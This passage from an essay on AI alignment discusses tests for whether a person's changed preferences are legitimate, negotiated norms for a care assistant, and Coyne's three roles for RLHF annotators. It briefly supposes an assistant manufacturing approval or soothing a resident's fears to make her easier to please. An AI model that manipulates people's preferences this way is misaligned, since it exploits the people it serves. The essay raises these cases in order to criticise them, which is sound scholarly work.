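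| She was free to resist or stop | A man could close a video app at any time, but each clip is enjoyable, and after six months he trusts nobody | A drinker enters a clinic that won't let him leave for 30 days, and comes out glad to have lost the craving |
| She endorsed the change both before and after | A man approves a hundred small changes one at a time and ends up with views he would have rejected at the start | A man brought up to despise his neighbours would have refused to change, but comes to like them |
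| The same method could not have produced the opposite view | A scare about burglars sells cameras by exploiting a fear, and would never persuade anyone to remove them | A girl loves the town she grew up in, and would have loved another if her parents had moved |

Combining the tests helps with some of these cases. The alarm company's stories pass the test for accuracy, but the company could probably have steered Ana the other way with true stories about humiliating false alarms, so they fail the last test. But requiring a change to pass all four tests would be too strict, because it would rule out the reformed drinker and the man who learned to like his neighbours.

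The tests also have different weaknesses when an AI developer uses them. Endorsement afterwards is the easiest to measure, but a system trained on approval can also manufacture it most easily. Freedom to stop is harder to fake if the developer records how often people try to leave the dialogue and what happens when they do, though this won't protect people who never want to leave.

If the new preference fails the test, the assistant should slow down rather than treat the failure as proof that the preference doesn't count. It might keep the old rule for another week, give Ana the considerations it had left out, and ask her again. Waiting does little harm if the new rule isn't urgent. But if her father could fall tomorrow, keeping the old rule is risky too. A delay also favours the judgement Ana made in March, whether or not that judgement should take priority.

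### Norms for the assistant's role

Another response is to rely less on anyone's preferences. Tan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people will trade one value against another. They think preferences shift too much with time and context to be the target for a general assistant, and would instead aim for the ideal of a good assistant.

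Relatives, residents and nurses might agree that a care assistant should never mislead a resident, never argue a family into a rule because it produces fewer complaints, and always call for help when someone is unconscious. This agreement would have settled part of the dispute over Alice. An assistant that soothed her fears to make her easier to please would break these norms, whichever version of Alice the developer consulted. They would also protect Ana's freedom to change her mind, because nobody would first have to decide which of her views was the real one.

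Norms don't remove the problem entirely. The people who negotiate them will form some of their preferences during the negotiation, and the order of the agenda may influence them just as the topic for the evening influenced the families in the building. Everyone could also accept that a good assistant respects privacy and keeps people safe, and still disagree about the hard case of a conscious man who says he is fine but can't get up. But agreed norms leave people fewer cases to argue about, and they argue in the open about what the assistant may do to people.

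Developers who hire annotators face a version of the same question, because they have to decide what an annotator's judgement is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it. The role affects whom a company should hire and what it should ask them:

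| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | As noise, which the designers can overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this reply true? | As a sign that someone may be mistaken |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of what the company wants to measure |
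| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | As a dispute to settle by a fair rule |

Companies often check annotations by measuring how much annotators agree. Coyne points out that this suits extension and evidence about facts, but not the other two uses, where people may disagree for good reasons. He also argues that a company doesn't give a lone annotator authority just by hiring her. In his view, authority requires a representative group, which he compares to a small legislature, and a company that has agreed to be bound by the group's decisions.

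These roles also affect whether annotators should deliberate before they answer. If a company wants to know what the public thinks now, it shouldn't give annotators a weekend of briefings, because they would no longer represent a public that hasn't had one. If it wants evidence on whether a long wait on the floor is dangerous, it should give annotators the medical facts first. If it wants a group to decide how much privacy residents must give up for safety, the members need time and balanced information, and the company shouldn't discard their verdict because it preferred their first impressions. Under the extension model, deliberation is useful only if it brings annotators closer to the designers' view.

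Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into parts and matching the annotators' role to each part. The developer of Ana's assistant could let its own staff set the tone of the messages, ask doctors about the risks of a fall, and ask a representative group of residents and relatives what the assistant may do without permission.

The same distinction applies inside Ana's family. She can speak with some authority about how many calls she is willing to take at night. Her view on how much privacy her father should give up is mainly evidence of what he would want. More reflection might make it better evidence, but it doesn't give her the authority to decide for him as long as he can answer for himself.
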